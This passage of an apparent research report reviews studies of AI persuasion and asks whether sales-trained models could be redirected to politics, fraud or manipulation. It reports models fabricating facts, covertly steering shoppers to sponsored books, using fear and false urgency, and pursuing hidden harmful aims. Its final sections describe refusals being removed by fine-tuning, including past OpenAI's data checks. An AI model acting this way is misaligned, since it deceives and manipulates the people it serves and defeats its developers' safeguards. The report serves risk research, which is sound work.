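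The trained prosecutors were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a larger model might find better honest arguments. But the models in the tool markets were much more capable, and all of them exaggerated without any extra training. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o involved real users, though it is unclear how much of the flattery came from rewarding their approval.

It is therefore credible that an outcome-only reward gives a model no reason to avoid deception, and that deception often increases when listeners can't check what they hear. How much it would increase with real customers is unknown. Much depends on whether the reward ever reflects the consequences of a lie. Suppose an honest pitch sells to 60 of 100 shoppers and a dishonest one sells to 90. A reward for completed sales favours the dishonest pitch. If 40 of its buyers return the product and the developer subtracts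 returns, the dishonest pitch scores only 50, and the honest pitch scores higher as long as fewer than 10 of its own buyers return the product. But returns take weeks, and training rewards are often based only on what happens within minutes. Subtracting returns would also not deter lies that customers never discover.

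## Which parts of the skill carry over to a new goal

Reusing a commercial persuasion model can change its listeners, its topic or its purpose. A model that sells car insurance has new listeners if it starts serving a different group of drivers, and a new topic if it starts selling home insurance. If someone uses it to win votes or to talk pensioners out of their savings, its purpose changes, and its listeners and topic usually change too. Exaptation strictly requires a change of purpose, but most experiments have changed only the listeners or the topic.

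A seller has to work out what the customer cares about, build rapport, choose arguments, answer objections and decide which facts to leave out or, if dishonest, to make up. Some of these abilities seem to carry over to a new goal more easily than others. Asking "What worries you about this?" works as well in a scam as in an insurance sale, but a clear explanation of how insurers treat depreciation is of little use outside insurance.

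### Reading the listener and building rapport

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to win agreement in simulated conversations about health care, money, work, education and relationships. Another language model played the listener, with hidden instructions that included a reason to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being pushed. The persuader had to discover that reason by talking to the listener.

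To find out which replies helped, Liu and colleagues questioned the listener after every one, out of the persuader's sight. They asked whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the approach was persuasive and whether the listener felt more open than before. For each question they subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and they averaged the results into a belief score between −1 and 1. The reward for each turn was

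reward = (belief score after the turn − belief score before it) / 2

Suppose the persuader asks a patient what worries them about a treatment, and the belief score rises from −0.6 to −0.2. The persuader earns 0.2 for the question, although the patient hasn't agreed to anything yet. The persuader also received a reward at the end, which depended mainly on whether the listener accepted or refused.

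The trained model learned to ask about the listener's concerns first and to leave detailed plans and requests for a commitment until later. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question about those concerns. In 120 new scenarios, it won full agreement 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models that had only instructions. The trained model's advantage came mostly from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision, since outright refusals were uncommon with every system.

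Rapport alone achieved much less. The untrained model also made the listener feel fairly well understood, but the listener never became more open to the proposal. A version that Liu and colleagues rewarded only for raising the belief score, not for the final decision, won full agreement in 19.2% of scenarios. Making someone feel heard and getting them to commit therefore look like separate skills, and a companion model might give a new user much of the first skill but little of the second.

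Liu and colleagues trained the persuader against a single listener model, Qwen3-14B, then tested it on that model and two others in 60 scenarios. It won full agreement from Qwen3-14B in 52% of them, from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. With all three listeners, it beat the untrained persuaders it was compared with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the new listeners followed the same written rules for resisting and deciding, and the scenarios came from the same five fields. The results are good evidence that the skill transfers to a new artificial listener, but they provide little evidence about its effect on people.

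### Choosing arguments and answering objections

There is less evidence that skill with arguments and objections carries over. Kirti and colleagues tested their insurance-selling system on DEAL, a collection of travel negotiations, partly because its travellers also resist offers and weigh trade-offs. Another language model rated the replies. With a small Llama model writing the replies, the average rating rose from 2.41 for the untrained model to 2.79 for the full system. On insurance, it rose from 2.86 to 3.95, so the gain on travel was about a third as large.

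Even that gain is uncertain, because the full system scored slightly worse than a Llama model trained only by imitation on two of the automatic measures of how closely replies matched the recorded ones. The conversations were also fixed in advance, so no traveller could be persuaded or walk away. Kirti and colleagues argue that the component that picks a persuasion strategy learned patterns that are not specific to insurance, while the component that writes the reply still depends on the subject.

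That division is plausible. Recognising that a customer is worried about cost, and deciding to answer with facts instead of sympathy, could help in many settings. But a voter who objects that rent control will reduce the supply of housing needs an argument about housing, which no amount of training on insurance calls would supply. The test also changed only the topic, not the purpose, because travel bookings are still commerce.

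### Withholding and inventing facts

A persuader can gain a lot by choosing what to reveal, without saying anything false. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed this in their theory of Bayesian persuasion. Suppose that 30 of every 100 used cars on a website are reliable, and that buyers will purchase any car that is at least 50% likely to be reliable. An assistant that tells buyers everything sells 30 cars. Another assistant recommends all 30 reliable cars and 30 of the 70 unreliable ones, and discloses nothing else. Half of the recommended cars are reliable, so buyers take all 60, even if they know exactly how the assistant chooses.

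A campaign could use the same arithmetic as the car example to decide which findings about a policy to publish, so theory gives some reason to expect selective disclosure to carry over well. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the theory to build a training task. A small Llama model with 3 billion parameters argued for claims taken from debate sites and similar collections, and was rewarded more the further a simulated listener moved towards the claim. It also became more persuasive to listener models of a different design from the one used in training. To check the simulation, 45 people reviewed 149 conversations between other models and mostly found the listener's changes of mind reasonable. Here too, the study varied the listener but kept the same purpose, winning an argument about a public question.

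Fabrication is the only part of the skill that these studies tested on a clearly different goal. Wei and colleagues took the models they had trained to win convictions and tested them on two new tasks. In the first, which had 211 versions, the model played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, using up to five facts, such as whether the house had a garage or a quiet location. In the second, which had 28 versions, it played a nutritionist urging a patient to change their habits, using up to five facts about what gives people energy. Both models fabricated substantially more than they had before the courtroom training, and the larger one's count more than doubled.

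This transfer was from a courtroom to a sale, while this report is mainly concerned with transfer from sales to other goals. The result still suggests that a model can learn fabrication as a general habit and not just as a way to win trials. The new tasks may have encouraged fabrication, since a model with only five facts soon runs out of true things to say. The listeners were again language models, and more fabrication may not have led to more viewings. A model redirected to a new goal could therefore keep lying even when it doesn't help its new user.

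### What makes a model persuasive about politics

The largest study of real people comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to move them towards a set position, and rated it again. They had to exchange only two messages to be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

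The researchers tested two ways of training a model to persuade. In one, the model learned to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted shift. Chai's reward model selected replies in a similar way to keep users talking.

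The table compares these methods with the other changes that the researchers studied. The models' total effects were mostly between 7 and 12 points.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.29 |
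| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

Model size mattered less than is often assumed. Larger models were reliably more persuasive among those the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models. Grok-3 was trained with an estimated twelve times the computing power of GPT-4o, yet it shifted people's opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for a newer version of GPT-4o. Personalisation had even less effect. Giving the model people's starting opinions and their reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party, never added more than one point.

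The amount of information in a conversation predicted success far better. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

These results count against the idea that a sales model would make a good propagandist. Sales training develops listening and rapport, and those methods did poorly here. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences without judging them, was less effective than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Supplying many claims about the issue worked best, and a model learns those claims in its initial training, not from selling insurance. Rapport could matter more in a fraud that runs for weeks and ends with a bank transfer than in a nine-minute conversation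 with a stranger about tax.

### The cost in accuracy

Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were more accurate than not. The most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under its other instructions. The reward model lowered the accurate share by 2.2 points in open models, while imitating successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points but added almost nothing to persuasion. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

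The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, and its persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, a drop small enough to be chance. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the study, suggests that inaccuracy may be a side effect of making many claims, because a model may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. The small rise in inaccurate claims makes this a mild test, however. It also doesn't show how well lies work in a sale or a fraud, where a single false claim about a product or a return on investment can decide the outcome.

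### How cheaply a small model can learn to persuade

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when the reward model chose its replies. Anyone can download a model of this size and run it on a good laptop. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* concludes that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models.

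The reward model, however, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further, so a far larger commercial model was choosing between the candidates the small model wrote. Anyone who wanted to do this without OpenAI would have to build the reward model from an open model, which might choose less well. They would also need their own data, because the researchers trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations and have withheld the raw text for privacy reasons. Although a small model is cheap to run, evidence about what persuades people is expensive to collect. A company that sells by chat collects similar evidence about its customers every day.

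*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 that used a simpler training method. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused when told to make a text more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on a collection of arguments about public issues, and finally on pairs of arguments, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other.

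Each of 835 Americans read the resulting texts on about ten political issues. The average change in attitude was 0.103 after the conspiracy stage and 0.178 after training on arguments, an increase of 73%. The last stage raised it to 0.185, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the refusals and adding the skill were thus separate steps, and both required only light training of a free model.

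The gain from imitation conflicts with the British result, where copying successful conversations barely helped. Dalmiere and colleagues used single texts instead of conversations, and they started with a model trained on text from conspiracy websites, which may have left more room for improvement. They did not preregister their plan, and their data violated some assumptions of the planned analysis. In their experiment, texts by GPT-4 moved people no more than neutral texts did, whereas in the British study a single message from GPT-4o moved participants by 6.1 points. These results therefore do not show that a small trained model persuades better than a large general one. The training and the test also both concerned public issues, so the purpose again stayed the same.

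### Would an instruction be enough?

Commercial training may hardly matter, because anyone can tell a general model to persuade. In the bookshop experiment, changing only the instructions more than doubled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. In the British experiments, the instruction to use facts increased persuasion over three times as much as the reward model did for commercial models. The largest gain came from an ordinary update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI presumably did not design to change people's politics. Political persuasiveness may therefore be a by-product of general training, in which case someone who wants it has little reason to look for a model trained to sell.

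Studies in which trained models beat instructed ones only partly answer this question. Javo beat GPT-5.2 in a trial run by Javo's maker, and Liu and colleagues compared their small model with fairly small or inexpensive general models. Both trained systems were also tested on the kind of work they were trained to do.

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether a commercial skill carries over to a new goal. The researchers, working at Adobe, collected pairs of tweets with similar meanings that the same company account had posted within 45 days of each other, where one had received clearly more likes. The researchers used millions of company tweets to train Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to predict likes and to rewrite weak tweets as stronger ones.

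The training taught Vicuna something that instructions could not. Given two tweets from a company it had never seen, the trained model picked the more popular one 77% of the time. GPT-4o, with ten examples in its instructions, was right 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Experts may not be able to close the gap by writing better instructions. At one large company, the budgets that marketers gave to more than 1,000 advertisements correlated only weakly with the results (0.04 to 0.21), although a budget is an imperfect sign of what a marketer expects to work.

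Singh and colleagues then tested the models on social issues. They used records of people who had stated an opinion, read an AI-written argument and stated their opinion again, and asked each model to predict the final opinion. The correlation between predicted and actual opinions was 0.07 for the original Vicuna and 0.47 for the version trained on marketing data. So data about which tweets people liked apparently helped a model predict opinions on public questions. But GPT-4o reached 0.51 without that training. The marketing data substituted for general ability in a small model, and there is no sign that they would have improved GPT-4o's predictions on this task.

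The test measures only whether a model can predict a reaction, not whether it can cause one. The models could also see each person's starting opinion, so a good score may not require much understanding of the argument. GPT-4o did better than the trained model at rewriting a company's tweet for a different audience, as scored by a judge model trained on the same tweets. General training also already teaches a model something about what people like. After Singh and colleagues trained Vicuna on 4 million examples with the labels reversed, it still picked the truly better tweet 38% of the time, while a model with no prior knowledge should have done so only about 20% of the time.

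Instructions give a model a goal and perhaps a method. Data on sales outcomes could add knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as which of two reasonable messages sold more, when in a conversation customers were ready to commit, and which customers gave in to pressure. A reward model can apply that knowledge to every reply. How useful the knowledge is for a new purpose probably depends on how much the new task resembles a sale. Investment fraud resembles one closely, since it also has to overcome doubts about price and risk and end in a payment. A political conversation is less similar because it involves no payment and people resist for different reasons.

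None of these studies measured how well a model trained to sell persuades people about politics or draws them into a fraud. A researcher could do so by training one copy of a strong general model on sales results and comparing it with a copy that lacks this training. Both would get the same facts and the best available instructions, and each participant would be assigned to talk to one of them. For politics, the difference may be small. Even a reward model trained on tens of thousands of political conversations made commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive, so detecting a benefit from sales data would probably take many thousands of participants. Sales training seems more likely to help with fraud, which an experiment could test using play money.

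## How strongly these systems move people

Several experiments have measured how much a general model can influence people when given a goal. The bookshop experiment is the clearest test of influence on purchases. Salvi and colleagues ran it as two studies in January and February 2026, with about 400 people in each of five groups. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so a reader would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time without any influence.

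| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

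The detection score is an average over the group. Each reader's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and readers who noticed no bias score zero.

Conversation alone made little difference. The gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot could have been chance, whereas the instruction to persuade added 34 points. The five models did not differ reliably from one another, so one page of instructions was enough to make any of them sell covertly.

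The models praised almost every sponsored book, so praise can't explain why readers chose one in some conversations and not in others. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to the other books or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that much of the persuasion came from underselling the alternatives.

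The stakes were low because the models were steering people between books that most of them valued at less than a dollar. The books cost $7.40 on average, and after choosing one, each reader could swap it for a dollar. Between 61% and 70% of each group did so, and in a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. Readers also had to promise not to look the books up elsewhere, which a real shopper can do in seconds.

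Salvi and colleagues interpret the swap results more favourably to the persuader. Readers whom the model had steered kept their book about as often as everyone else, which suggests that they were content with it. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. This is fair evidence against regret over a cheap novel, but little evidence about a laptop or a pension, where people have more reason to compare before they commit.

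### Why labels failed

Readers in the labelled group were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and they saw "Sponsored" beside each one. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of readers who saw no labels. The difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. Labels may help somewhat, but even a 15-point fall would leave more than half of the persuasive effect in place.

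Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers noticed whether a book was sponsored but didn't connect this to what the chatbot was telling them. The labels identified sponsored books, but the chatbot's persuasion was in its descriptions, including those of unlabeled books. Occasionally a model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A later experiment on politics helps explain which kind of notice works. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it and was told not to reveal its goal. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label.

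A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice and argued back more.

The bookshop warning falls somewhere between these two notices, because it revealed that the chatbot would promote some books but not that it would disparage the rest. Nobody has tested whether shoppers who read the full instructions would resist better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose 60 issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. People may stop reading such notices once they are common. When these skills are reused for manipulation, the larger problem is that a fraudster won't write a truthful notice.

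### The price of hiding

Instructing the persuasive chatbot to be subtle reduced its sales by a third, but also made fewer people suspicious. The unrestrained version made about 34 more sales per 100 readers than the neutral chatbot, and the subtle version made about 14 more. With the unrestrained version, 22 in 100 people reported some bias, compared with 15 in 100 with the subtle one.

The loss of persuasion came largely from dropping the methods associated with success. The unrestrained models gave flat descriptions to other books 42 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. In the subtle version, the gap was 8 points, and the models made less effort to tie sponsored books to the reader's tastes. Together with simple measures of style, such as the length of each description, these changes account statistically for more than 90% of the lost persuasion. A bias strong enough to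 sway most readers is detectable in the text, even if few readers notice it.

Hiding a model's attempts to persuade can reduce sales, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the seller. Someone who will never meet the customer again has little reason to do it, since more than three-quarters of readers noticed nothing even when the model didn't hide its persuasion. A well-known shop might accept fewer sales to protect its reputation. A covert political operation may have to hide its persuasion even if that makes it less effective.

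Hiding the persuasion seems to weaken it much more in politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

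Subtlety is probably only part of the reason. Everyone in the bookshop had come for a book, so every conversation gave the model a chance to persuade. A model trying to covertly change people's views on economic policy may rarely get that chance, because few people bring up the subject while asking a chatbot for a recipe.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The bookshop models had instructions to persuade, and some of what they did was fair salesmanship. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues looked specifically at manipulation, testing one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements.

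Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of one-sided cards, and the rest held a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which argued for one side. In half of these conversations, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, it was given the same hidden goal but instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or putting part of their bonus payment into a fund.

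An AI judge, which assessed only the policy conversations, found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. The 8.8% figure suggests that a hidden goal alone can produce some manipulation. Using the tactics more than three times as often helped the model on some measures but not on others.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health supplements |
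|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion became stronger | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative one did best | The version without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards |
| Opinion changed sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only the manipulative version beat the cards |
| Took a step that cost nothing | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
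| Put up their own bonus money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

In conversations about policy, the manipulative version did no better than the other on any measure. People in those conversations tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, two of its three most common tactics, and more when it disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations are weak and come from an exploratory analysis, but they are consistent with the idea that some manipulation puts people off.

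Success in one field did not predict success in another. The model did best on investment, less well on policy and worst on health. Firmly held views are unlikely to explain the gap between investment and health, since the funds and the supplements were both fictional and nobody had an opinion about them beforehand. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health may have made it duller, and participants did find it more repetitive on that topic. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive, so the model was compared against a higher baseline. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in nearly every comparison.

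Results from a bookshop are a poor guide to how the same model would persuade people about a ballot measure or a supplement. A company that tests its shopping assistant only on shopping will not learn how it would perform if someone redirected it. Studies can also easily overstate influence. In the policy results, the model got more people to sign a petition, but no more of them gave up money for the cause.

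### Harmful choices about money and personal problems

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which some assistants had the hidden aim of leading people to a bad decision. The 233 participants were given imaginary problems, either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a conflict with someone. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones, such as making an unnecessarily large purchase or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. The first was neutral and was meant to help, the second secretly favoured a harmful option, and the third did the same but also had a list of psychological tactics it could use.

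People using either manipulative assistant moved to a harmful option in about 60% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones. With the neutral assistant, the emotional figure was 12.8%, and the financial figure was 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results.

Sabour and colleagues' results show no clear difference between how easily people are swayed about money and about emotional problems, although the researchers conclude that people are easier to sway about money. Subtracting the figures for the neutral assistant leaves an added harm of roughly 25 to 33 points for money and 29 for emotional problems. The subtraction matters because people with the neutral assistant also made more harmful shifts about money, so those problems may simply have been harder.

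Giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics did not increase the harm, but it did make people more suspicious. On financial problems, 29% of people whose assistant had the list mentioned, without prompting, that it seemed to be influencing them, compared with 13% of those whose manipulative assistant had no list. Most people still called both assistants helpful. This resembles the DeepMind result, in that a model with a hidden aim does not seem to need a list of manipulative tactics, and using one can make people notice the manipulation. However, the groups were small, and the cases were imaginary, so nobody lost anything by choosing badly.

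Advertising is the most ordinary reason to give an assistant a hidden aim. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe research on a chatbot that worked personalised, undisclosed advertisements into its answers. Many participants said the AI had influenced them and their decisions. These self-reports are a rough measure, because people who don't notice the steering can't report it, and people who have just learned of it may blame it for choices they would have made anyway. Tang and Shin also warn that everyday conversations let a chatbot build a detailed profile of its user. Requests for help with a budget or a rash give a general assistant information that a shop would have to ask for.

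### From one conversation to a whole population

All these participants had agreed to take part, and nearly all talked to a persuader because researchers told them to. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone to talk. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds but calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part". Getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

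Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI, compared with $100 using traditional campaign methods, when the cost of reaching people is included. Conversations with a model cost almost nothing, but using one cuts the total by only a quarter to a half because reaching voters remains expensive.

The effects also fade. In the large British study of political persuasion, 36% to 42% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, but a campaign that talks to voters in September can't count on the full effect in November.

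Persuasive messages also compete with one another. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, but that a later correction reversed the increase. In an election, opponents can supply such corrections or use the same models to argue the other side.

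A simple calculation shows how much engagement matters:

change across everyone = effect on each person who talks × share of people who talk

Suppose a campaign invites 100,000 voters to discuss a policy with its chatbot, and assume 2% accept. If the conversation works as well as the open one in Kalla's experiment, 21% of those 2,000 people change their answer. That is 420 people, or 0.42% of the voters invited. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, the number falls to 168. If 10% accepted instead, 2,100 people would change their answer at first, and 840 would remain after a month.

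Even these numbers are probably too high. People who accept a campaign's invitation may already agree with it, and changing someone's mind about one policy may not change their vote. A rival with an equally good chatbot could also win back some of the voters who were persuaded. Still, a margin of less than one per cent can decide an election, so persuading a small share of voters can matter.

Evidence from actual campaigns is scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts strong experimental results with the lack of any evidence that AI is persuading people at scale in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals outside the laboratory, but stresses that the question is surprisingly hard to answer. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns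 in the 2026 US midterms experimented with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters, but this doesn't show that the messages changed any votes. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) makes the same point about known cases of misuse, such as extremist recruitment and foreign influence operations, which show that people are trying to use AI this way but not how well it works.

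The absence of visible effects is only moderate evidence that the effects are small, because a shift of half a percentage point in an election would be almost impossible to trace to a chatbot.

The experimental effects also extend to actions, such as donating money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI raised nearly three times as much real money for a children's charity as professional fundraisers did. Those donors, too, were already in the conversation when they were asked to give.

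### Assistants that people already consult

The case for restraint is weakest where people start the conversation themselves. Of the 2,012 readers in the bookshop experiment, 36% used an AI assistant every day and another 38% a few times a week. They were regular e-book readers recruited online, so the general population probably uses assistants less. Someone who asks an assistant which pushchair to buy is already paying attention to it. So is the user of a companion app, and a hint from the app as they leave can keep them there for another minute.

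The same calculation gives a very different result for shopping. Salvi and colleagues cite an industry estimate that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI help in December 2025. If all of those assistants had been instructed to promote sponsored products, and the instructions worked as well as they did with books, about eight of every 100 consumers would have bought a sponsored product because of the instructions (23 × 0.344 = 7.9). With the subtle version, about three would have.

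Those are upper estimates, because few companies would go that far and people choose a pushchair more carefully than a free novel. But the result is still about 19 times the 0.42 people in 100 whom the imaginary campaign moved. Most of the difference comes from engagement, since the effect on each person who talks is less than twice as large.

It also matters less in sales and fraud if the persuasive effect fades. A political message has to last until polling day, but a sales pitch or a fraud that ends in a single transfer only has to work until the person pays. Competing messages are also easier to keep out of a private chat, although a fraud victim can still mention the supposed investment to a friend.

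For politics, Kalla's stealth chatbot is the better guide to what a daily assistant could do, because its 1-point effect already accounts for how rarely the subject came up. To match that with an open conversation that has a 21-point effect, a campaign would need almost 5% of all voters to sit through it (1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.048). On an assistant with 50 million users, a 1-point effect would mean 500,000 people giving a different answer on one policy. Kalla nevertheless concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

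The harm also depends on what people would otherwise have done, as Tappin argues about chatbot research in general in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* A shopper without an assistant might use a search page that also puts paid products first. In the bookshop, that page barely changed what people bought. A voter who doesn't ask a chatbot about rent control might read a partisan website instead, and nobody knows which would influence them more.

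## Who could redirect a commercial persuader, and what they would need

The danger of redirecting a commercial persuader depends on who does it. An online bookshop and a fraud ring could use the same persuasive model, but the bookshop already has an audience and usually no reason to ruin it, while the fraud ring has to find people who will talk to it. A company can change the aim of a product it owns, a business that rents a model can change its instructions, and criminals or states can rent, copy or retrain a model. A model could also begin persuading people towards a goal that nobody gave it.

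### The owner changes the aim

The owner of a companion app or shopping assistant already has everything that training leaves behind, including the weights and customer profiles, as well as the customers. To redirect the model, it needs to add only a few lines of instructions or a new term in the reward. If a companion company went bankrupt and an investor with political ambitions bought it, the investor would get a model that people like, an app on their phones and years of their private messages. Unlike SCL, the investor wouldn't have to buy and match consumer files, because users have already told the app what they fear. A government could get the same result by ordering the company to cooperate. Such a change could reach every user within days, as OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did.

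The nearest public example of a political change to a commercial chatbot came in May 2025, when Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the subject was so out of place. Someone more careful would have slanted only the conversations in which the subject came up anyway, as Kalla's stealth chatbot did. There is no well-documented case of a company secretly turning a sales or companion model to politics, which may mean that such cases are rare or that companies have hidden them well.

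An owner already reaches many users, so its main constraint is other people. Engineers have to make the change and may leak it. Users can compare answers, and if customers catch the company working for someone else, it may lose the business that pays for the model. A government order weakens these constraints because it can silence staff and bind the company's rivals.

An early sign of redirection would be a sale of the company, or new terms that let the company use old conversations for new purposes. Researchers could also put the same questions to an assistant every week and check whether its answers on one subject have all moved in the same direction. They would need test accounts with different histories, since Williams and colleagues found that a model can treat most users well and single out a few.

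### An operator rewrites the instructions

Operators usually can't change a model's weights, but the bookshop experiment showed that one page of instructions can have a large effect. To redirect the model to a new purpose, an operator would also need facts about the subject and customers who want to discuss it, and people rarely ask a shop about subjects unrelated to what it sells.

This keeps most redirection by operators small. Each operator reaches only its own users, and the developer can monitor its traffic and cut it off. An advertiser usually controls even less, because it supplies a product and a budget while the platform writes the instructions. Small distortions can still add up when many operators have the same incentive, as they did in the tool markets that Tang and colleagues simulated.

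The evidence from outside the laboratory concerns firms that sell both advertising and propaganda. OpenAI (2025) describes an operation that used its models to promote a news brand called Newstop Africa and to make promotional material for what looked like commercial companies in Russia, including advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI thought this mixture was consistent with a company running covert influence campaigns for hire alongside ordinary advertising. If so, the staff used the same persuasion skills for both kinds of work, with help from a general-purpose model.

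The developer is in the best position to notice this kind of redirection early. It might see a furniture shop's assistant discussing an election, or instructions for the model to hide who is paying for a recommendation. Complaints and refund requests come later, and customers who never discover that the assistant misled them won't make any.

### How readily ordinary models comply

If general models refused to persuade people of harmful things, anyone with bad intentions would have to train a model or steal one. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. Each model received instructions to argue for one of 600 statements "as if your life depends on it". GPT-4o played a user who barely believed the statement and also judged whether each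 reply was an attempt at persuasion.

All ten models argued for every harmless statement, and most also argued for conspiracy theories. Only the Claude models refused on some politically controversial subjects. The models differed most on statements that almost everyone would call harmful, such as calls for mass murder, torture or human trafficking. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for these in most cases, and Claude 4 Opus in about 30%. Claude 4 Sonnet and a small Llama model refused most of them. Compliance therefore didn't simply rise or fall with a model's general ability.

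Kowal and colleagues then retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. They got past the checks on training data, and the model's refusal rates on the harmful statements fell from 10–40% to 3% or less. Someone who wants a compliant persuader may therefore be able to make one from a commercial model without access to its weights.

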